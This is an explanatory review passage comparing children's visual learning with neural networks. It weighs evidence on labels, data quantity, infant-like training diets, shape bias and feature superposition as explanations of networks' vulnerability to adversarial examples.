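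The children also already had five to seven years of experience seeing and naming things, and Qiu and Leong leave pretrained networks to future work. Their most secure result is therefore that the children and the network ordered size and shape oppositely, a difference too large to come from small differences in scoring. They did not run adversarial attacks on the network, so the experiment supports the claim that the two learners differ but does not connect the difference to adversarial examples.

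### Networks that learn without class labels

Training a network without labels is a direct test of the label explanation. Self-supervised learning does this with a training task made from the images themselves. A typical method makes two views of a photograph by cropping it and changing its colours, then trains the network to give both views similar internal codes. Many methods also train the network to give different photographs dissimilar codes. To measure what the network has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train one final layer, a set of weighted sums, to turn its codes into category names.

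*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised networks with a supervised one. All eight had the same basic design and trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, but only the supervised network used labels in its main training. It classified 76.1% of unaltered images correctly, while the others classified between 68.9% and 75.3% correctly.

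In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, removing labels from the main training made little difference to a network's accuracy under strong attack. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps, at the larger of the two budgets tried, left the supervised network with 0.28% accuracy and the seven self-supervised networks with between 0.14% and 1.20%. Three of the seven did worse than the supervised network. At the smaller budget, four did better and three did worse. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised networks were generally more robust. Averaged over all the attacks, the best of them, MoCoV3, kept 40.5% accuracy, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network, but that average includes attacks that barely affect any network, such as one that changes a single pixel.

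The final layer still used labels, so someone could blame it for the errors. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, ruled this out by attacking the internal codes directly. Their attack has no category to aim at. It looks for the small change that moves an image's code as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

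Here *f* is the part of the network that turns an input into an internal code, and *d* is the distance between two codes. To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with the distances between the codes of randomly chosen photographs.

In all six self-supervised networks and the supervised one, an attack with 50 steps and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) moved the typical image farther from its original than the two images in 99.9% of random pairs were from each other. With only five steps, the figure for PixPro, one of the self-supervised networks, was 14%, which would have made it look very stable. The budget is larger than the usual 8/255, so the result may be less extreme for smaller changes.

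The choice of self-supervised task did matter on another measure. The test was to alter each of two photographs to resemble the other inside the network. If the altered second photograph gets closer to the original first one than the altered first photograph does, the network can no longer reliably tell the two apart. This happened for 92% of pairs in the supervised network, 34% to 46% in four of the self-supervised networks, and 92% to 93% in the other two. So training without labels can keep images apart better than supervised training, but it doesn't always.

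Self-supervised learning trains a network to give similar codes to a photograph and its cropped or recoloured copy. This may not protect the network much against adversarial examples, because the changes are random, like the noise that barely protected Goodfellow and colleagues' network. A child who sees a dog from slightly different angles also gets ordinary variation rather than the worst case, so slowly changing views may not be enough to explain human robustness either.

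### Networks that learn from captions

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, is closer to a child who hears people talk about what they see. It learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text instead of a fixed list of categories. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes how one network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP's answer is the phrase whose numbers point in the direction closest to the picture's. This works without training CLIP on those particular categories. Researchers have since trained a similar model on recordings from one child's point of view.

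Captions are still supervision, as Hernandez-Garcia would insist, but they are much looser than ImageNet labels. A caption may mention several things, or leave out the most obvious one. This looseness did not protect CLIP from adversarial examples. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that, under small perturbations of at most 1/255, CLIP's average accuracy over a range of test datasets was 17.38% against a ten-step attack and 1.74% against AutoAttack. *Robust CLIP* (2024) likewise describes both CLIP and supervised classifiers as not robust.

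Systems that answer in sentences have the same weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image network to a language model. On a standard image-captioning test, changes of at most 4/255 cut LLaVA's score from 121.30 to 12.86. Replacing CLIP's image network with one built to resist attacks raised the score under attack to 60.68 but lowered the score on unaltered images to 106.80.

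Learning from text also seems to have brought a new weakness. If someone adds a misleading word to a picture, CLIP may name the word instead of the object. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was on average about 35 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than standard classifiers. People can see the added word, so these pictures are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Still, CLIP's errors on them make it hard to argue that richer language alone produces a more human-like classifier.

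According to the same benchmark, CLIP is vulnerable to small changes because its training included no adversarial examples. Experiments that add them, still without class labels, support this explanation. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) trains a network to give a photograph and its attacked copy similar codes, and reports robustness comparable to supervised adversarial training.

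Petrov and Kwiatkowska adapted an existing self-supervised network in a similar way, using only ten more passes through the data. The share of photograph pairs that the network could not keep apart fell from 92% to zero, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to between 57% and 60%. The gain was smaller in a practical test where they altered pictures of cats and dogs to make a classifier mistake one for the other. With three attack steps, the attacks' success rate fell from 34% to between 15% and 19%. With 50 steps, it barely changed, from 76% to between 72% and 76%, though the successful changes were easier for people to notice.

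Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples whether or not they are trained with labels, and adversarial training makes both kinds more resistant. This is strong evidence that labels are not the main cause of the vulnerability. Something else about how children learn words may still matter, such as their prior knowledge of objects, which none of these networks had.

### How much data robust learning needs

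A different explanation is that networks have enough examples to be accurate but too few to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied an artificial problem with two categories, in which every example is a fixed pattern plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The label *y* is +1 or −1, θ is the pattern the learner must discover, *z* is random noise with a typical size of 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, so that the pattern always has the same sign, and averages the results. It classifies a new example by multiplying it by this average, value by value, and checking whether the sum is positive or negative.

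Suppose each example has 150,528 values, as a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph does. The pattern is +1 or −1 at each value, and the noise is ten times as strong. After a single training example, the learner's estimate of the pattern is mostly noise. Even so, the total for a new example in the +1 category averages about 150,000, with a typical variation of 39,000. The learner is right more than 99.9% of the time because the noise in the estimate and the noise in the new example mostly cancel in the total.

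Suppose an attacker changes each value by 0.5, a twentieth of the noise. The attacker can use the learner's estimate to choose whether to raise or lower each value, so that every change reduces the total. The estimate's values have an average size of about 8, so the total falls by 0.5 × 8 × 150,528, or about 600,000. This is four times the learner's margin, so the learner gets almost every attacked example wrong.

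More examples help because averaging removes noise from the estimate. After 30 examples, the estimate's values have an average size of about 1.7, and the same attack takes away only about 84% of the total. The learner gets more than 99% of attacked examples right, so robustness in this problem takes about 30 examples, although one is enough for accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification, whatever learning method is used. In their model, each example is a fixed pattern plus independent noise, and no method can be reliably robust until the number of examples reaches a level that grows roughly with ε²√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each example and ε is the most an attacker can change each value. They also showed that the extra data is unnecessary when each value is either black or white, because a learner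 can round off the attacker's changes before classifying. Photographs fit neither description, so the theorem doesn't establish how much more data robustness needs for real images.

The extra examples needed for robustness don't have to be labelled. If they did, the theorem would make human robustness hard to explain, since children hear so few things named. In the worked example, a learner with one labelled example can already name new ones almost perfectly, so it can label the next 29 itself and average all 30. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They let an ordinary classifier label a large set of extra images, trained a robust network on them, and obtained better resistance to attack than from the labelled images alone.

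Hours of unlabelled viewing are therefore a better measure of a child's data than the number of times someone names an object for the child. These hours can't be converted directly into a number of examples, because successive views of one dog are nearly identical and the theorem assumes that examples are independent. The dog's movement may also provide information that separate photographs lack.

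A large supply of examples is not enough to make a network robust. CLIP learned from about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains and was still easy to fool. Carmon and colleagues gained robustness from extra images because they also trained the network to resist attacks on those images. If the child's many hours of looking do explain human robustness, something in the child's visual system or way of learning must produce that robustness from ordinary experience, without training against attacks.

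## What children see while they learn, and networks trained on similar input

What a child sees also differs in quality from a network's training pictures. ImageNet photographs are sharp and fully coloured, and the training program shuffles them, so each is unrelated to the one before. A newborn's view is blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, and it changes gradually. Some developmental scientists think this poor start helps make human vision robust. This is easy to test on networks, because a program can blur or fade the photographs before the network receives them.

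### Vision in the first years

Researchers estimate that newborns have roughly 20/600 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what most adults can make out at 600 feet. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), an adult with normal sight can distinguish about 450 pairs of light and dark stripes across an object that takes up 15 degrees of the field of view, while someone with 20/600 vision can distinguish about 15.

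Newborns also miss faint differences between light and dark. The ability to detect them, called contrast sensitivity, matures more slowly than sharpness of vision. Sensitivity to colour also starts near zero.

Young infants also see unusual scenes. Linda Smith, a developmental psychologist, says in Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* that recordings from head-mounted cameras show infants surrounded by simple, high-contrast views such as lights and the corners of ceilings. According to *ModelVsBaby*, an Indiana University project on which Smith collaborates, infants first see long stretches of fairly stable input, then busier scenes centred on objects as they learn to sit, reach and move about during the first year.

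Lu and colleagues support their argument with evidence from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgeons remove the cataracts, these children can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a face are arranged. They may have missed the blurred stage because their visual system had already matured somewhat by the time they could see. But they had also gone without detailed vision for weeks or months, which could do harm by itself. Experiments can separate these two explanations, at least in networks.

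What a learner gets from poor input also depends on how it learns. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, placed filters based on infant measurements in front of small networks that learned by prediction. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be read from what the network had learned. A network trained directly on the same filtered input accounted for 57% of the variation in position. So the blurred pictures still contained information about position that the prediction network had not learned.

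### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

The shape bias that helps children learn nouns also appears when they recognise pictures. Researchers measure it with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Someone who answers "aeroplane" has gone by shape, and someone who answers "elephant" has gone by texture. The score is

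$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two *N*s count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. Most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever their design and however many pictures they trained on.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that names the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in 10, and something else in the other 60 scores 0.75, although it is wrong about the shape most of the time. So a high score doesn't show that a network recognises shapes well.

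For this reason, Lu and colleagues ran a second test using IllusionBench, a set of pictures that each have a shape hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a medieval village. People see the cat easily. An ordinary network named the hidden shape in 8.71% of the pictures. A network trained on photographs with altered textures, a known way to get a high cue-conflict score, named it in 14.32%. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, named it in 15.17%.

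Toddlers can take a simpler test, the ModelVsBaby benchmark, in which a child hears the name of one of eight familiar categories and picks the matching picture from a small set. The pictures are photographs, silhouettes, blurred photographs, objects built from simple solid forms, or isolated patches of detail. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that children did about as well with silhouettes, which have no texture, as with photographs, and worse with the other three kinds. Larger networks generally did better on the benchmark than smaller ones, but results depended strongly on the kind of picture.

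The toddlers found blurred pictures harder than silhouettes, even though their own vision was blurry at first. Early experience of blur evidently doesn't stop it from causing difficulty later.

### A network with the eyesight of a growing child

Lu and colleagues based a training schedule for neural networks on the development of human vision, and called it a developmental visual diet (DVD). They combined decades of measurements into three curves that show how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision change from birth to age 25. Each pass through the training pictures corresponds to an age, and the program alters every picture to match vision at that age before the network receives it. The rest of the training is ordinary supervised learning on labelled photographs.

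Sharpness sets the amount of blur. For a picture *w* pixels wide and a visual acuity *x*, written as a fraction such as 20/600, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x}$$

For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels, which removes most detail. At 20/100 the blur is 1.5 pixels, and at 20/20 it is 0.3, which is hardly noticeable.

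Contrast takes more work. Any picture is a sum of regular light-and-dark waves, some broad and some fine, some strong and some faint. The program splits the picture into these waves, deletes those whose power falls below a threshold, and puts the rest back together. At an age of *t* months the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\;1)}$$

Here *P*ₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and *C*ₜ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ is the age in months after which the threshold starts to fall faster. In two of the three main versions β is 0.0001, so if *C*ₜ is zero, the filter removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When *C*ₜ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the filter removes nothing.

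For colour, the program mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself. The mix is all grey at birth and has full colour in adulthood.

The three main versions simulate development at different speeds. Each training pass covers one month in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P. Training lasts 300 passes, so DVD-S reaches the simulated age of 25 only at the end, while DVD-P reaches it after 75 passes. The versions also differ in their contrast settings. All testing used sharp, full-colour pictures.

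On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a network with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34. DVD-S raised it to 0.90, the level of a four-year-old, and DVD-B to 0.83. Across the settings that Lu and colleagues tried, accuracy tended to fall as shape bias rose. The ordinary network classified 62.99% of the photographs correctly. DVD-B's accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower, and DVD-S, with its higher shape bias, was less accurate still. DVD-P, which had the shortest simulated childhood, had a shape bias of 0.70 and was more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.03%.

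Results on the hidden shapes in IllusionBench suggest that the gain in shape bias was not just an artifact of the cue-conflict score. A DVD-S network trained on ImageNet identified only 36.21% of the shapes, but that was about four times as many as the ordinary network. The DVD-B schedule also increased shape bias in eight other network designs and in networks trained without labels.

The order in which a network sees blurred and faded pictures, and not just their variety, contributes to its shape bias. Lu and colleagues gave a network the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 months of simulated development, this network had a clearly lower shape bias than one that went through the stages in the natural order.

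Lu and colleagues also let some visual abilities mature while keeping the others at adult level throughout. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur, but blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with colour raised it to 0.44. Contrast raised it to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong, broad waves in a picture carry an object's overall form, while faint waves carry mostly texture, even when they are broad. Blur removes fine waves of any strength but leaves the faint, broad ones. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

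*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the development of two pathways in the visual system, also found that networks rely more on overall shape when they start with degraded input. The paper suggests that poor early input, including what a fetus hears before birth, may help later skills develop across several senses.

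### Moving objects and a child's own camera

The DVD schedule uses separate photographs. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025; presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026) instead introduces CATDiet, which trains self-supervised networks on videos in which a camera circles a single object. Blur and greyness fade in stages, and the network learns to represent neighbouring frames similarly. CATDiet has no contrast stage, although Lu and colleagues found that contrast was the most important part of their schedule.

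The colour stage has a human counterpart. Children who gain sight late, after the colour-sensitive cells of the eye have matured, are markedly worse at recognising grey pictures than coloured ones. Their long period without sight is another possible cause, as with the cataract evidence on faces.

Movement carries information that a single photograph lacks. One network classified 83.0% of test pictures correctly when it learned to match real neighbouring frames, but only 70.6% when the neighbours were replaced with artificially warped copies of a single frame. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found a compatible result with a different method. They trained general-purpose networks on the views that an agent gets as it moves around, and the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. In controlled experiments, they traced the change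 to the number of different views of the same object.

CATDiet did much less for shape bias than DVD. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of network on recordings from one child's head camera, using CATDiet for the first 30% of training and standard pictures after that. The resulting shape biases, which they describe as human-like, ranged from 19% to 45%, and the gains over standard training ranged from 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points. Their score isn't directly comparable with that of Lu and colleagues, because it covers only three categories and divides by a larger pool of pictures, but the gains are still small. On silhouettes, one of the four networks clearly improved and another got worse.

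The camera recordings come from SAYCam, a collection of video from three young children. Orhan and Lake (2024) used it in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* to measure how much a general-purpose network can learn from what one child sees. Their main dataset was 194 hours of video from a child who wore the camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months. They trained self-supervised networks on the frames, froze their weights, and tested them on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining objects in a picture.

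Averaged over the tasks, the best network trained on this one child's video did about 70% as well as the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet. Training on a tenth of ImageNet gave a similar result, and an untrained network scored 19% on the same measure. The network trained on the child's video had grouped dogs together and vehicles together without any labels. Video from the other two children gave similar results.

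The networks were also sensitive to the background in a way that a person would not be, and more so than the ImageNet network. A child's recordings come largely from a few familiar rooms, and Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many backgrounds before it can ignore the background.

It isn't clear that the child's point of view had much to do with the result, since a similar amount of head-camera video from adults gave 66%, and short YouTube clips gave 75%. The networks' input also differed from what a young child sees. The camera recorded in colour and without the blur of newborn vision, and the training methods treated the frames as separate pictures. The three children together supplied only about 40 days of waking experience, which Orhan and Lake put at roughly a hundredth of a realistic amount. Unlike a child, the networks couldn't choose where to look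 or what to pick up.

### Resistance to distorted pictures

These studies mostly measure robustness with distortions such as blur, snow, static or heavy file compression, which researchers call corruptions. Researchers choose corruptions without using the network, whereas an attacker uses the network to choose what to change. A network can therefore work well on pictures half covered by snow and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

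People can recognize objects in corrupted images from an early age. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) collected 23,474 answers from 146 children and 9 adults, and compared them with five networks trained on datasets of different sizes. They wanted to know whether human robustness comes from a very large amount of visual experience, and found that this robustness was essentially in place by the age of five. Older children were more accurate overall, but mainly because they had learned more categories. The distortions were the same for everyone, so the experiments don't measure how children would do against an attack aimed at them.

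Training on human-like input makes networks considerably more accurate on corrupted images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. At high severities, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality problems such as compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly as people's did. The gain on noise is stronger evidence of a general benefit than the gain on blur, because the training schedule includes blurred pictures but never adds noise.

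Cai and colleagues used a standard score that divides a network's errors on 15 kinds of corruption by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. A score of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. With one network design, the full CATDiet reached 72.0%, while blur, colour and continuity alone each gave about 85% to 87%. In the networks trained on the child's head-camera video, starting with CATDiet lowered the score on distorted frames by 3.6 to 11.4 percentage points compared with standard training.

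Order also mattered in this work. A network trained from grey to colour scored 84.8%, one that received the stages shuffled scored 87.3%, and one trained from colour to grey scored 94.1%. Full colour from the start gave 90.8%. Some other comparisons with shuffled stages are less informative. In one, the shuffled network classified only 16.8% of undistorted pictures correctly, compared with about 80% for the others, so its training had more or less failed.

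Neither Cai and colleagues nor Orhan and Lake tested their networks with adversarial attacks. Orhan and Lake did test theirs on 17 versions of ImageNet with changes such as added noise and altered colours.

### Resistance to attacks

Lu and colleagues did run attacks, and human-like training helped. At the greatest strength they tried, the accuracies in per cent were as follows:

| Attack | Greatest strength | Ordinary network | DVD-B |
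|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.001 | 17 | 40 |
| Fast gradient method | 0.3, on a different scale | 13 | 32 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.001 | 11 | 39 |

The fast gradient method, like the sign method, takes a single step, but it follows the gradient itself rather than only its signs. All three figures for DVD-B are more than double those for the ordinary network. Each figure is an average over three trained networks of the same kind.

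The attacks were very weak, though. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this work, a strength of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the attacked photograph would normally undo the attack. The usual attack strengths on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are 31 and 16 times as large. At the usual ImageNet strength, the most robust network on RobustBench gets 62% of pictures right under AutoAttack. DVD-B gets about 59% of unaltered ecoset photographs right, and an attack of strength 0.001 reduced that to 39%.

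The white-box tests used only these three attacks, not AutoAttack. Against DVD-B, the repeated steps of projected gradient descent did barely more damage than a single step. The loss may simply rise in nearly a straight line over such a short distance, or the gradient may be uninformative. AutoAttack would have helped to rule out the second explanation.

Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", a term that normally refers to attacks made without access to the network's parameters, such as transferred ones. Theirs were three kinds of random noise. At the strongest noise level, DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network for two kinds, and about three times as accurate for impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white. Spread over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the strongest noise changes a typical colour value by about a quarter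 of its full range. These results are further evidence about corruptions, but they don't test resistance to a directed attacker.

The comparison with adversarial training shows that a network's resistance to attacks can differ greatly from its resistance to noise. Lu and colleagues trained control networks against projected gradient descent, with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The controls did well on the white-box attacks but worse than DVD-B on random noise, and DVD-B was about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise. DVD also took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues call it a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is fair for corruptions, but they offer no evidence that it is competitive for attacks at the budgets other researchers use.

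Lu and colleagues repeated in May 2026 that their networks are closer to people "on every hallmark of robust vision tested". The improvement on corrupted images is large, and a second group using a different schedule also found an improvement. The evidence for improvement against attacks comes from one study, with changes of at most a quarter of the smallest difference in pixel value that the image format can store.

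Across the three DVD versions, resistance to these weak attacks rose with shape bias, but this does not show that the networks resist them because they rely on shape. Lu and colleagues also measured the shape bias of an adversarially trained network, which scored lower than every DVD version and well below people. A network can therefore resist attacks without a human-like preference for shape.

The contrast filter could be responsible for both effects. Of the three abilities, contrast on its own produced the largest gains in both shape bias and protection against attacks. Early in training, the filter removes the faint waves from every picture, so the network can't lower its loss by relying on them, and an imperceptible perturbation is also a faint pattern. This explanation is a conjecture, and it requires the early effect to last, because the filter weakens during training and the pictures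 attacked at the end are unfiltered. Attacking the network that received its stages in random order would help test it, but Lu and colleagues report that control only for shape bias.

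## Distributed representations and parameterised functions

A concept can be described as a pattern of activity spread over a great many units, such as nerve cells, and a learner can be described as a mathematical function with fitted parameters. These descriptions answer different questions, and both apply to brains and to networks. One common view applies the first only to people and the second only to networks, and so holds that children and networks differ in what learning produces, rather than in the labels or the pictures. If that were right, better training pictures could never close the gap.

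### Two descriptions of one system

The idea of a distributed representation comes from research on artificial networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast it with a local representation, which has one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. Four units that can be on or off could represent four animals locally, but they can form 16 different patterns.

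These researchers were trying to model human thought. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) built a model of memory from simple units that excite and inhibit one another through adjustable connections. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began by asking what makes people smarter than machines, and mentioned that people are much better at perceiving objects in natural scenes. So the property that supposedly separates people from networks is one that researchers worked out by building networks.

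Distributed representations are attractive as an account of concepts because similar things can have similar patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by slightly changing the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network now also tends to predict that gorillas like onions. A designer could prevent this by making the animals' patterns orthogonal, so that multiplying any two unit by unit and adding the results gives zero. But then nothing the network learned about one animal would carry over to another. Hinton and colleagues call this carry-over generalisation when it helps and interference when it does harm.

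A parameterised function specifies how an input and the parameters determine an output:

$$y = f(x;\theta)$$

For an image classifier, *x* is the picture, θ the parameters and *y* the scores for the categories. The formula gives an output for every input, but does not specify how the system represents a dog internally. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses both descriptions for the same networks. The simplest networks map input patterns straight to output patterns and have no internal representation. Hidden units between input and output let a network form one, and the procedure that fits the parameters also shapes this representation.

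Two networks can compute the same function when only one of them uses a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues describe two networks that turn a word's spelling into its meaning. The first has a middle unit for every word. In the second, which has the distributed code, each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as four-letter words with the same beginning, and the network activates only the features of meaning that every active middle unit supports. Both networks can give the same meaning for the same spelling.

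A brain also fits the description of a function, provided the function includes the brain's current state:

$$(y_t,\, s_{t+1}) = f(x_t, s_t;\theta)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the sensory input at one moment, *s*ₜ is the activity already present, θ is the set of connection strengths, and *y*ₜ is the signal to the muscles. This description is correct even though nobody can write the function down and learning keeps changing θ. Recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the same units, have this form.

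Researchers have also compared how brains and artificial networks represent information. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network, a function with fitted parameters, trained on a task with colours, moving stimuli and a cue indicating whether colour or motion mattered. The network's code was distributed, and about 22% of its units responded to both the cue and the stimuli. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, show similar mixed responses.

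### Senses, memory, feedback and action

A child still differs from an ordinary image classifier. The child has several senses, remembers what happened a moment ago, can look again from another angle, and has a visual system with many feedback connections. Most classifiers in attack experiments receive one still picture and process it in a single forward pass. But engineers can build all of these features into a network, so they distinguish the child from one kind of network, not from fitted functions in general.

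Feedback is the most plausible source of protection, because it can repair errors. Hinton and colleagues simulated a word network with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 units for features of meaning, and trained it on 20 words. The meaning units were connected to one another, so a nearly correct set of features would settle into the familiar pattern for a word. After long training, the network got the meaning right 99.9% of the time. When the researchers removed one middle unit, the network made a few errors on each of several words but did not lose any word completely.

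This tolerance of accidental damage doesn't show that distributed codes resist attack, though it may be why people expect them to. An attacker picks the change that does most harm. In 10,000 tests of the simulation with a missing unit, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those cases it produced the exact meaning of a different word, because feedback had pulled the damaged pattern to the wrong familiar one. If an attack pushes a pattern past the halfway point between two concepts, feedback of this kind would pull it the rest of the way to the wrong concept instead of correcting it.

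*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on animals that had to combine a memory with what they saw to choose left or right. Neurons that mixed the two kinds of information formed an efficient code for the correct direction. This shows that memory changes how a brain uses visual input, but the experiment did not involve misleading images, so it is not evidence about adversarial attacks.

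Several senses and freedom of movement might help in two ways. First, they could supply extra evidence at the time, since a child can touch a real dog or walk round it. This can't explain why people correctly name an attacked photograph on a screen, where they can do neither. Second, touch and movement could shape the child's visual code during learning, so that it works better even on a still picture. Pandey and colleagues' networks did come to rely more on shape when they learned from a moving agent's views. But CLIP learned from pictures and text and remained easy to fool, so a second source of information is not enough by itself.

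### How overlapping features interfere

A code can be distributed without any overlap between its features. Suppose two units represent "fur" with the activities (0.6, 0.8) and "wheels" with (−0.8, 0.6). Both units take part in both features, but multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding the results gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A later layer can therefore measure how much fur is present without also picking up wheels. Two units can hold only two non-overlapping patterns, so any third feature must overlap with at least one of them.

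Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (normally one per unit), so the features' directions have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet categories using a final layer of 512 numbers.

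This can work because most features are absent from most pictures. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, connects superposition to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements. Recovery is possible if nearly all the numbers are zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual situation as having far fewer active features than units and far fewer units than features.

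To read out one feature, a later layer multiplies the current activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If *h* is the activity of the layer, *a*ᵢ the strength of feature *i*, and *v*ᵢ its direction, scaled to length 1, the readout of feature *j* is

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The sum is interference from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with feature *j*. The sum has few terms for ordinary pictures. Networks can also learn to subtract a fixed amount from the readout and replace negative results with zero, which removes small amounts of interference.

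Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the network subtracts 0.3 from the readout of the target. An ordinary picture might contain three of the 100 features at full strength. They add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the readout, and the subtraction cancels it. An attacker instead activates all 100 features, each by only 0.05:

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

After the subtraction, the network still registers the target at 0.2, although the attacker did not alter the target itself. If the 100 small changes had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.05, which the subtraction would remove.

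A better threshold would not solve the problem. The simplest arrangement with these overlaps is a layer of 100 units in which the 100 features are orthogonal to each other and the target is a 101st feature, pointing in the direction of their sum. Activating each of the 100 by 0.05 then produces exactly the same activity as activating the target by 0.5, so no later computation can tell the two cases apart. If the network relies on few features being active at once, as it must for superposition to work, it will respond as if the target were present.

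The arithmetic is the same as for the weighted sum over 150,528 colour values, with features in place of pixels. Hinton and colleagues used it to explain how one set of connections can store many patterns. When a network learns a new pattern, many tiny changes to its connections add up for that pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones. An attacker looks for inputs where the cancellation fails. Superposition extends Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account by giving a reason why some directions are more dangerous than others. The danger depends on how a network has arranged its features, and two networks of the same size may arrange them differently.

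### Superposition and attacks in small networks

Researchers can test this account most directly in networks small enough for them to know every feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that such networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, according to a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

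Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. The training data ranged from having every feature present in every example to having each present only a tenth of the time. The rarer the features were, the more of them the networks stored per unit. The attacks changed the input by a tenth of its average length, in a direction meant to make the reconstruction worse.

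Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation was about 0.99 with the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. Changing how rare the features are also changes the data, so these networks differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the attacks harder.

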